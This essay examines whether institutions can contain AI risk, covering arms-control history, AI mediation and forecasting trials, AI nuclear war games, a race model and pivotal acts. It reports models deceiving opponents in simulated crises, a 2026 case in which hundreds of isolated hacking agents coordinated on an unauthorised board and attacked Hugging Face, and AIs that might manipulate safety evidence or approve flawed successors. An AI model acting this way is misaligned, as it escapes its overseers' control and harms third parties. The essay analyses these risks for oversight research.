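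In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen that month, he asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, according to a Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)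 reports that Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The incident channel resembles the communications link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could prevent an accidental war, which would be very valuable, but it does not limit anyone's AI, just as the 1963 link did not limit anyone's weapons.

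### Sears's explanation

The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, in which he calls it "macrosecuritization" when states treat a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and take extraordinary action against it.

Sears studied three attempts: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. In each case he looked at whether leaders of the great powers came to see the danger mainly as a threat to humanity or as a matter of national security. He expected this to depend on three things:

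- how stable the balance of power was
- how much influence and what interests the people making each argument had at home
- what the leaders themselves believed about the threat.

He found that the success of an attempt depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. Attempts fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

Governments can fail to agree on controlling a dangerous technology even when they all say they want control, as happened with atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear facilities, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each demand made sense to a government that expected the other to cheat. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

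Sears's conclusion that great powers cooperate when they reach a consensus risks being circular, because reaching a consensus is already close to cooperating. His three conditions make it more informative, since a researcher could in principle check them before knowing how the negotiations ended. But three cases are very few, and he finished the study of AI before the first summit.

Rivalry also can't be the whole explanation. The superpowers worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and they jointly promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Rivalry seems to do the most damage when the dangerous thing also gives one rival power over the other.

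Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, responds to the danger of nuclear weapons by calling for better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security", in which rivals seek safety together. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears's earlier work by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why they might ask, since it has probably made everybody safer but also lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to others.

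### What separates success from failure

| Case | Cheap substitute? | Visible harm? | Few producers? | Easy to verify? | Shared interests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox | Nothing to give up | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes, in time | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Mirror life | Little to give up | No | Yes | Untested | Yes, so far |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | For some, an ally's protection | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
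| Superpowers' nuclear arsenals | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | At times |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear powers | Rarely | No | No | Partly |
| Pandemic sharing | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Superintelligence | Partly, narrower AI | Not before it exists | Yes, for now | Partly | Disputed |

Visible harm matters less than it may seem in getting catastrophic risks under control. The nuclear arms race went ahead after Hiroshima, and the Pandemic Agreement is still unfinished after COVID-19, whereas scientists gave up mirror life before it had harmed anyone. Having few producers makes control easier, but it didn't stop two superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

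Shared interests and easy verification matter most in these cases. Governments did best where nobody could gain much by cheating, or where others would quickly notice. They did worst where a government could hope to gain a military advantage by cheating and could hide it. This is only a pattern in a small sample. Even if each of the five features were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and only a handful have occurred.

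People can also create some of the favourable conditions. DuPont developed substitutes once it expected to need them. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory for decades, then accepted them in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. An unfavourable row in the table therefore doesn't mean an agreement will always be impossible.

Superintelligence looks more like the superpowers' nuclear arsenals than like CFCs, because leaders may believe that whoever gets it first will dominate the world. It has few potential producers now, but better algorithms could increase that number.

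### What the past can and cannot prove

If institutions had allowed humanity to die out, nobody would be left to write their history. Suppose 99 of 100 planets with careful institutions survived a century, as did 50 of 100 planets with reckless ones. Historians on all 149 surviving planets would find that their institutions had never allowed an extinction. They would have to look at near misses and smaller disasters to tell whether their institutions were careful or reckless.

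This problem affects nuclear weapons less, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it. The 81 years without one are therefore evidence that the annual risk is low, though weak evidence. The chance of such a run is 92% if the annual risk is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, so someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower risk by about two to one. The crises of 1962 and 1983 are a reason to be less optimistic than that.

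Most of the cases also weren't existential risks. Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years without threatening to end humanity, and COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years. Governments could correct their mistakes, as they did by tightening the Montreal Protocol, but they couldn't do so after human extinction.

On the other hand, governments might try harder if they believed that everyone could die, so their failures over lesser dangers may understate how well they would do. The risk of nuclear war is the best test available, since leaders have long feared that such a war could destroy civilisation. They built communications links, inspected each other's missiles and dismantled most of their warheads. They later let the last limits on their arsenals expire.

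### How much distrust is justified

Distrusting institutions in general would be a mistake. Governments have eradicated smallpox, are repairing the ozone layer, and have kept most countries that could have built nuclear weapons from getting them. Anyone who applied the theory of public goods mechanically in 1960 would probably have predicted failure in all three cases.

But step 1 of the argument for friendly AI is that unaided institutions will not bring existential risk down *and keep it down*, and their record of keeping risks down is much weaker. New START lasted 15 years. Suppose a better treaty came up for renewal every 15 years and had a 90% chance of renewal each time. It would come up six times in a century, and the chance of it being renewed all six times would be about 53%. A lapse needn't cause a catastrophe, and countries can negotiate a replacement, but existential security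 would require them to keep renewing or replacing the treaty for as long as the weapons could be built.

Strong distrust is therefore reasonable for dangers that rivals can turn into power and hide from one another. Biological weapons already fit that description, and superintelligence may come to fit it as algorithms improve. For such dangers, step 1 is more likely true than false. It is far from certain, because people have had only about 80 years of practice, and several of their best verification methods didn't exist until someone needed them.

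## Whether present AI systems help people coordinate

Forethought hopes that AI will supply inventions for today's dangers similar to those that let the superpowers check each other's promises. Researchers have run several randomised experiments on whether AI helps small groups of people agree. They also have good evidence that AI can forecast events, but hardly any that this improves officials' decisions. There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI can help rival states make agreements that hold.

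### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI mediation comes from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system mediates in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

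1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes in a simulated election.
4. The members rank the best drafts and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

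Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one random member of each group the mediator. The mediators got some training and the promise of a generous bonus if their group liked their statements best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where the human mediators took minutes.

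The machine also brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, as if one group in five had moved from three–two to four–one and the rest had not changed. The score did not change in groups where people only read one another's opinions.

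However, opinions seemed to converge just as much when a human mediator wrote the better statement. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, who listens to everyone privately. An AI mediator would still be useful, because few groups can afford a human one and an AI could serve thousands of groups at once.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The machine cannot check facts, so if a group is misinformed, it may produce a well-written statement of the group's false beliefs.

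Forethought's proposed negotiator would also listen to each party in private and look for terms that all of them could accept. But the people in these experiments had no secrets to protect and gave up nothing by agreeing. A government that agreed to arms limits would have to scrap some weapons.

### Later trials

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation between three charities. The stakes were small but real, since the experiment paid out $7,200 and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where it went. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that asked questions when the conversation seemed to be going wrong.

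Neither kind of AI significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. People still preferred having the AI, often because they thought it included everyone, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before.

The AI also changed where the money went. With the questioning AI, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than without AI. The average charity received a third of each budget, so this is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues think the AI sometimes repeated an unusual proposal from one member, making it look like a natural starting point. They had not planned to test for changes in donations to individual charities, and with two kinds of AI and nine charities, about one of the 18 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test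 by chance. But this shift passed a much stricter test, so it is probably real. An AI mediator could therefore influence a negotiation without anyone intending it to, even while the negotiators felt it was treating them fairly.

AI may do more good before a discussion than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

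The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than the video groups. They gave fuller reasons, showed more respect for counterarguments and tried harder to find agreement. The effect was fairly small, at 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. Most of the gain came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy, which are the ones that need help. But the scores came from the same AI model that had acted as the chatbot. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against people, who reviewed 108 messages, and found them reliable. Their main measure was also the quality of the discussion, which can be high even when a group doesn't reach a deal.

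One-on-one conversations with an AI have had less consistent effects. In *Beyond argumentation*, AI conversations that used Socratic questioning made people's political views more moderate, but only some of the effect remained a month later, and it hardly spread to other issues. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment with 527 Americans in which debating exercises with AI were not generally better than those without it at improving attitudes towards political opponents. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared language model conversations to deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens meet to discuss policy. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not, and they left people's views slightly more spread out than before.

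That last result gives some reason to doubt Shulman's hope that opponents with separate AI advisers will come to agree. He was thinking mainly of factual questions, on which accurate advisers should give similar answers, but many political disputes are about values. In those disputes, the Habermas Machine had an advantage over an adviser that hears from only one person, because it read everyone's opinions and its task was to find a statement they could share.

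DeepMind researchers Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such tools have been demonstrated many times, but there is relatively little research on how well they work. Overall, the trials support the claim that AI can help small groups of strangers find common ground, at least when a mediator would help and nobody has much to lose.

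### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) tried similar methods during a war, as they describe in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. From April to July 2024, they worked with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own online dialogue, and then all three held one together.

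People wrote statements anonymously and voted on one another's. One method for finding common ground ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, which stopped the largest group from outvoting the others. A statement with 95% support on one side and 40% on the other would score 40 and rank below one with 70% and 65%. A language model combined the best statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed them, and everyone voted again. This produced ten statements, five of them addressed to world leaders, each supported by at least 84% of every side.

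Reaching that level of agreement during a war is impressive. But these people had already chosen to work for peace, and the project had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. Konya and colleagues call it a case study, not research. None of the statements bound a government or an armed group.

The United Nations has held more than 60 dialogues on the same online platform since 2020, including some during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. These dialogues let negotiators learn quickly what many people would accept, which helps when leaders want peace but fear that their own side will reject it. They help less when the leaders themselves want to keep fighting.

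### AI against the best human forecasters

Good forecasts could help officials prepare for dangers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

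On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and AI systems had entered the contest, which is run on a website where people forecast world events, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The best systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test these systems on past events, giving them only the information available beforehand, and adjust them based on the results. Human forecasters can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

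AI forecasting improved quickly, but professional forecasters still beat AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, though one of those leads was small enough to be luck. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that AI was still not as good as its professionals, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters is disputed. ForecastBench, as Epoch AI explains, uses some questions generated from databases and others taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while new AI systems keep joining. ForecastBench therefore has to compare scores on different questions using a statistical adjustment, which becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has an interest in the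 answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current betting price on market questions, which is already a good forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying that price. None reliably beat it after allowing for luck. With this many forecasters, about 26 would have appeared to beat the price at the usual 5% standard even if all of them had been exactly as good as it. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so this result makes the contest less informative but doesn't show that people are still ahead.

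The Metaculus Cup didn't have a frozen human score. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against treating them as strict tests. It still judges that AI is now close to human performance. That seems the safest conclusion, and most people expected much less a year earlier.

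### From a forecast to a decision

Officials usually need to know what would happen *if* they did something. Scott Alexander discusses such conditional questions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were working on a new test.

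Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that friendly pairs of states have a 2% chance of going to war and hostile pairs have a 10% chance, and that arms treaties don't change these odds. If 80% of the pairs that sign treaties are friendly, but only 20% of the pairs that don't sign are, the chance of war is 3.6% with a treaty and 8.4% without one. A perfect forecaster would report that war is less likely between states with a treaty, but a minister would be wrong to conclude that signing one would cut the risk by more than half.

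Nobody can properly test a forecaster on existential risks, because the tests need events that happen often. If one AI puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, the chance of a decade without one is about 99% by the first estimate and 90% by the second. Such a decade would therefore barely help officials decide which AI to trust, even though the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 10% by one estimate and 63% by the other. Officials could test the AIs on related events, such as military exercises or laboratory accidents, but they would still have to assume that skill at predicting those carried over to existential risks.

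Forecasting companies already have some government customers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. But nobody seems to have published a trial of whether officials with AI forecasts make better decisions than officials without them. A government could run one by giving the forecasts to a random half of its departments and comparing the results.

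Forecasts can help rivals avoid war only if both sides believe them, and one side may not. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told the newspaper he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. If governments start to see forecasting as a military advantage, they will keep their best forecasts secret.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

AI has done worse in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended action. Both sides then secretly chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

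At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and many of the models went further. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 in which the model went at least as far as each step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
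| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive moves. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

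The models also deceived each other. Claude mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

No model made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the available actions were concessions. The most peaceful choice any model made was to return to the starting position. The Cuban missile crisis ended because both governments made concessions, one of them in secret, so a leader who relied on these models in 1962 might never have been advised to make a concession.

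Payne's results come from a small number of games, and the scenarios encouraged aggression. In some scenarios, a country that backed down could lose its allies or its government. Every game produced a winner, which left little reward for compromise. The scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways too, so the deadlines may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change. Payne also had the models act as leaders rather than advisers. A model asked to list a president's options might include concessions it would not have chosen itself.

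No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that they would have been more careful than the models. An earlier war game offers some evidence that they would. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and small changes in the scenario's description strongly affected their behavior. Rivera and colleagues had also found a tendency to escalate in several models that year, using simpler scenarios. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, but Payne's results with newer models are still worrying. Until somebody tests AI crisis advisers with real officials, governments have more reason to use AI for forecasts than for advice on when to fire.

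### Advice that people find hard to resist

Good advice helps only if leaders listen to it, and AI may be very good at getting people to listen. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

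This could help a cautious adviser convince a president to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, but it could equally help a careless or dishonest one convince him to ignore it. Persuading somebody is also different from informing him, since a listener who can't resist a good argument for a true claim may also accept one for a false claim.

Combined with the charity experiment, the finding weakens the idea that people can keep control simply by making the final decision themselves. In that experiment, the AI changed how people gave away real money while they thought it was being inclusive. Similarly, an AI could lead a minister to a particular treaty through the order in which it raised the options, even if the minister approved every clause. Officials could protect themselves by consulting AI systems from several companies, or by using Drexler's kind of adviser, which predicts the results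 of each option and has no stake in the choice. Neither safeguard has been seriously tested in government.

### AI agents that share a resource

If states someday let AI systems negotiate for them, it will matter whether those systems can cooperate. Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. In the fishing version, the agents catch fish and talk each month, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

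Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes. If each of the five agents catches 10, they leave 50, which grow back to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If each catches 12, they leave 40, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for all of them to catch 12. A little greed can therefore destroy the fishery within a few months, much as in Alexander's lake.

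In GovSim, all but the strongest models of the time usually destroyed the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, as Ostrom's fishers in Alanya could, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

More capable models are not always more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often failed to cooperate in a public-goods game, while some ordinary models cooperated well. Payne describes a 2025 experiment in which he and a colleague had models make almost 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when exploited, and Claude adapted to its opponent.

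A state choosing a negotiator from these models might well pick the ruthless one. If its rivals did the same, they could all get worse agreements than human diplomats would have made. These games are weak evidence about AI tools that help human negotiators, though, because the models acted for themselves and had no treaty to enforce the limits on fishing.

### Inspectors that nobody has tested

The evidence is weakest for verification, which may be the most important task. Forethought proposes AI arms inspectors but reports no trial of one. Nobody appears to have publicly tested an AI inspector that two rival states would both have to trust, whether for weapons or for the computing power used to train AI.

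A useful trial would have to measure false accusations as well as missed violations. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a year and two of them involve real cheating. An AI that catches 95% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of honest sites would make about two correct accusations and ten false ones. Human inspectors could investigate each accusation, but they would then see the secrets the AI was supposed to protect. If they didn't investigate, an accused state could dismiss a true accusation as another mistake.

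Researchers could test such a system without a treaty. One team could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre while another used AI to look for it, and they could publish how often the run was found and how much confidential information leaked. A system that passed might still fail against a government willing to spend billions on cheating, but if it failed the test, negotiators would know not to depend on it.

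### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI inspector would also have to stay under the control of the people who installed it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that was not supposed to be a target.

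METR found no sign of a general plan against people. The AI agents seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and OpenAI had assigned them hacking tasks. About 500 agents did not take part. But hundreds of agents coordinated on something their operators did not want, and the operators' attempt to keep them apart failed.

Forethought's sealed arms inspector would depend on the same kind of isolation, and OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents. An inspector on one small machine without a network connection would be much easier to contain than 1,200 agents doing hacking exercises, but governments would want to see people try to break its containment.

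Using several inspectors would help less if they could coordinate. If three inspectors each miss a tenth of violations and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same violation only once in a thousand cases. If they can communicate and share a reason to hide something, three may be no better than one. States could reduce this danger by using models from different companies and isolating them from one another more successfully than OpenAI did.

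## Whether distrusted institutions can build friendly AI

People who distrust institutions and hope that friendly AI will protect or repair them would have to rely on those same institutions, such as governments or companies like OpenAI, to build it. OpenAI's failure to keep its own agents apart is a problem for that hope.

### The circularity objection

As an argument, the problem looks like this:

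1. Firms and states compete too hard and make too many mistakes to keep existential risk low by themselves.
2. Building friendly AI takes at least as much restraint and competence as keeping existential risk low by other means.
3. The same firms and states would build the first superintelligence.
4. So the first superintelligence probably won't be friendly.

Supporters of friendly AI can't reject premise 1, because their own argument starts from it. If the other premises are also true, only institutions that could manage without friendly AI would be able to build it. Good reached much the same conclusion in 1998, when he decided that international competition would let the machines take over.

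Premise 2 is not obviously true, because institutions can fail at one task and succeed at another. Governments that never agreed on inspections for biological weapons still eradicated smallpox. Supporters of friendly AI have three replies to the objection. One careful team might succeed while everyone else fails. Limited AI might improve institutions before they attempt anything more dangerous. And building one safe machine might take less cooperation than guarding against every danger forever.

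### How a race makes the first AI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why competing teams might build a dangerous AI even though none of them wants a disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

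Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader is 0.4 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing a safety just below 0.2. Disaster is then about 80% likely, but the team prefers a 20% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.4, so that the other team can't win even by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety of 0.8.

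The table gives the average risk of disaster when *µ* is 2, meaning the gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
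| 0.5 | Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Only its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| 0.5 | Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, because a team with, say, four rivals will probably lose unless it takes risks. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If *µ* is 4 and the enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

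Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A weak team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is weak, and a leader that can't see a rival close behind has no special reason to hurry. They thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That has changed, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when teams know they are nearly level.

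Despite this finding, letting outsiders inspect AI companies could help, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. An inspector who told each company only that its rivals were taking precautions could make it easier for all of them to do so.

The percentages depend on the values chosen for *µ* and *e*, so they are illustrations and not forecasts. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to do this at any speed, ending the race would only give people time to learn. But the model also leaves out laws, customers and employees, which can all deter recklessness.

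### One careful team

In the model, a team takes every precaution if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Such a team might build a friendly AI, but another team could still build an unfriendly one a year later. To prevent that, the first team might carry out a pivotal act, a single use of its AI that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. For example, it could release tiny robots that find and destroy other people's AI chips, or hack into rival companies and delete their work.

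The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticises such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He says he has heard dozens of people argue that AI is dangerous, that somebody will eventually build an unsafe one if other projects continue, and that the first team with a safe AI should therefore shut the others down by force. Critch accepts everything except the conclusion. He argues that a company developing advanced AI will probably develop other alarming abilities first, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

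He also thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The team would have to hire people who were comfortable being hostile to the rest of the world. Other organisations would not want to work with it, and as the team grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Employees who left would tell rivals about the plan, who would then take more risks because they feared an attack.

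If two companies that know each other's capabilities start with an enmity of 0.5, and one learns that the other plans to destroy its computers, enmity might well rise to 1 on both sides. In the race model, that would raise the risk of disaster from 23% to 42% before anyone had carried out a pivotal act.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them.

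One commenter on his post replies that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts mostly agree that it would be better for governments to act, but they don't expect to persuade any. This reply was stronger in 2022, when few governments had thought about the danger. The United States and China are now discussing it, but they are still nowhere near an agreement to stop dangerous projects.

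Another commenter sees a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and a plan that uses a weaker AI, which is easier to make safe, has to rely more on politics.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes many smaller acts by many people and institutions in place of one large act. He admits that this takes more coordination but thinks it involves less extreme risk. A commenter summarizes Yudkowsky's disagreement as roughly that anything strong enough to stop dangerous AI, including Critch's own example of an "AI immune system", will be politically unacceptable at present. Critch's proposal also relies on institutions, so it is no answer to someone who thinks institutions are bound to fail.

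*Pivotal acts means something specific*, a LessWrong defence of the idea, objects to general arguments such as the claim that heroism never makes a big difference. It argues that advanced AI would be new in world history, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts proves little. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Critch's objections, which are about how particular people would react to a particular plan.

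A single careful team can do most to protect everyone if being first with AI gives it a decisive lead, but in that case it is also least likely to build the AI safely. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander points out that nobody won lasting power by being first with electricity, cars or computers, because others soon caught up. Being first with AI would be decisive only if AI improved itself so fast that a rival six months behind could never recover. The makers would then have no chance to correct a system slightly cleverer than people before it became vastly cleverer.

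A pivotal act might need less than this, since an AI could perhaps disable data centres without being far smarter than people. Alexander agrees that if somebody learned how to align AI, we should want that person to win, though he would rather have everyone adopt the solution. One careful team might therefore get around the objection, but only if it has a large lead, finds a technical solution that nobody has yet found, and keeps its rivals from learning of its plan.

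### Limited AI first

Forethought's approach suggests that people could avoid the problem more gradually, by using limited AI to improve institutions, which could then build better AI. Premise 3 would fail because the firms and states that eventually built superintelligence would no longer be the ones people distrust today.

The tools have to exist before dangerous AI does, and people need a way to check each one without having to trust it. Otherwise they could be relying on a faulty AI to approve its successor.

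They can test several of the tools by comparing forecasts with what happens, sending a DNA company fake orders for dangerous viruses to see whether its screening catches them, and hiding a forbidden training run to see whether an AI inspector finds it. Research by AIs on how to make AI safe is much harder to check. If an AI reports that a proposed superintelligence would be friendly, nobody can safely test that claim by switching the superintelligence on.

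Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about whether AI is safe, and that they may also be good at deception. In that case, it recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

Suppose people build five generations of AI, each of which helps to check the next. If each new generation has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw and the checks catch 90% of flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. If the checks catch only half, that chance rises to about 23%. The risk could be higher still, because an AI with a hidden flaw might deliberately approve others like it, so a single failure could undermine all the later checks.

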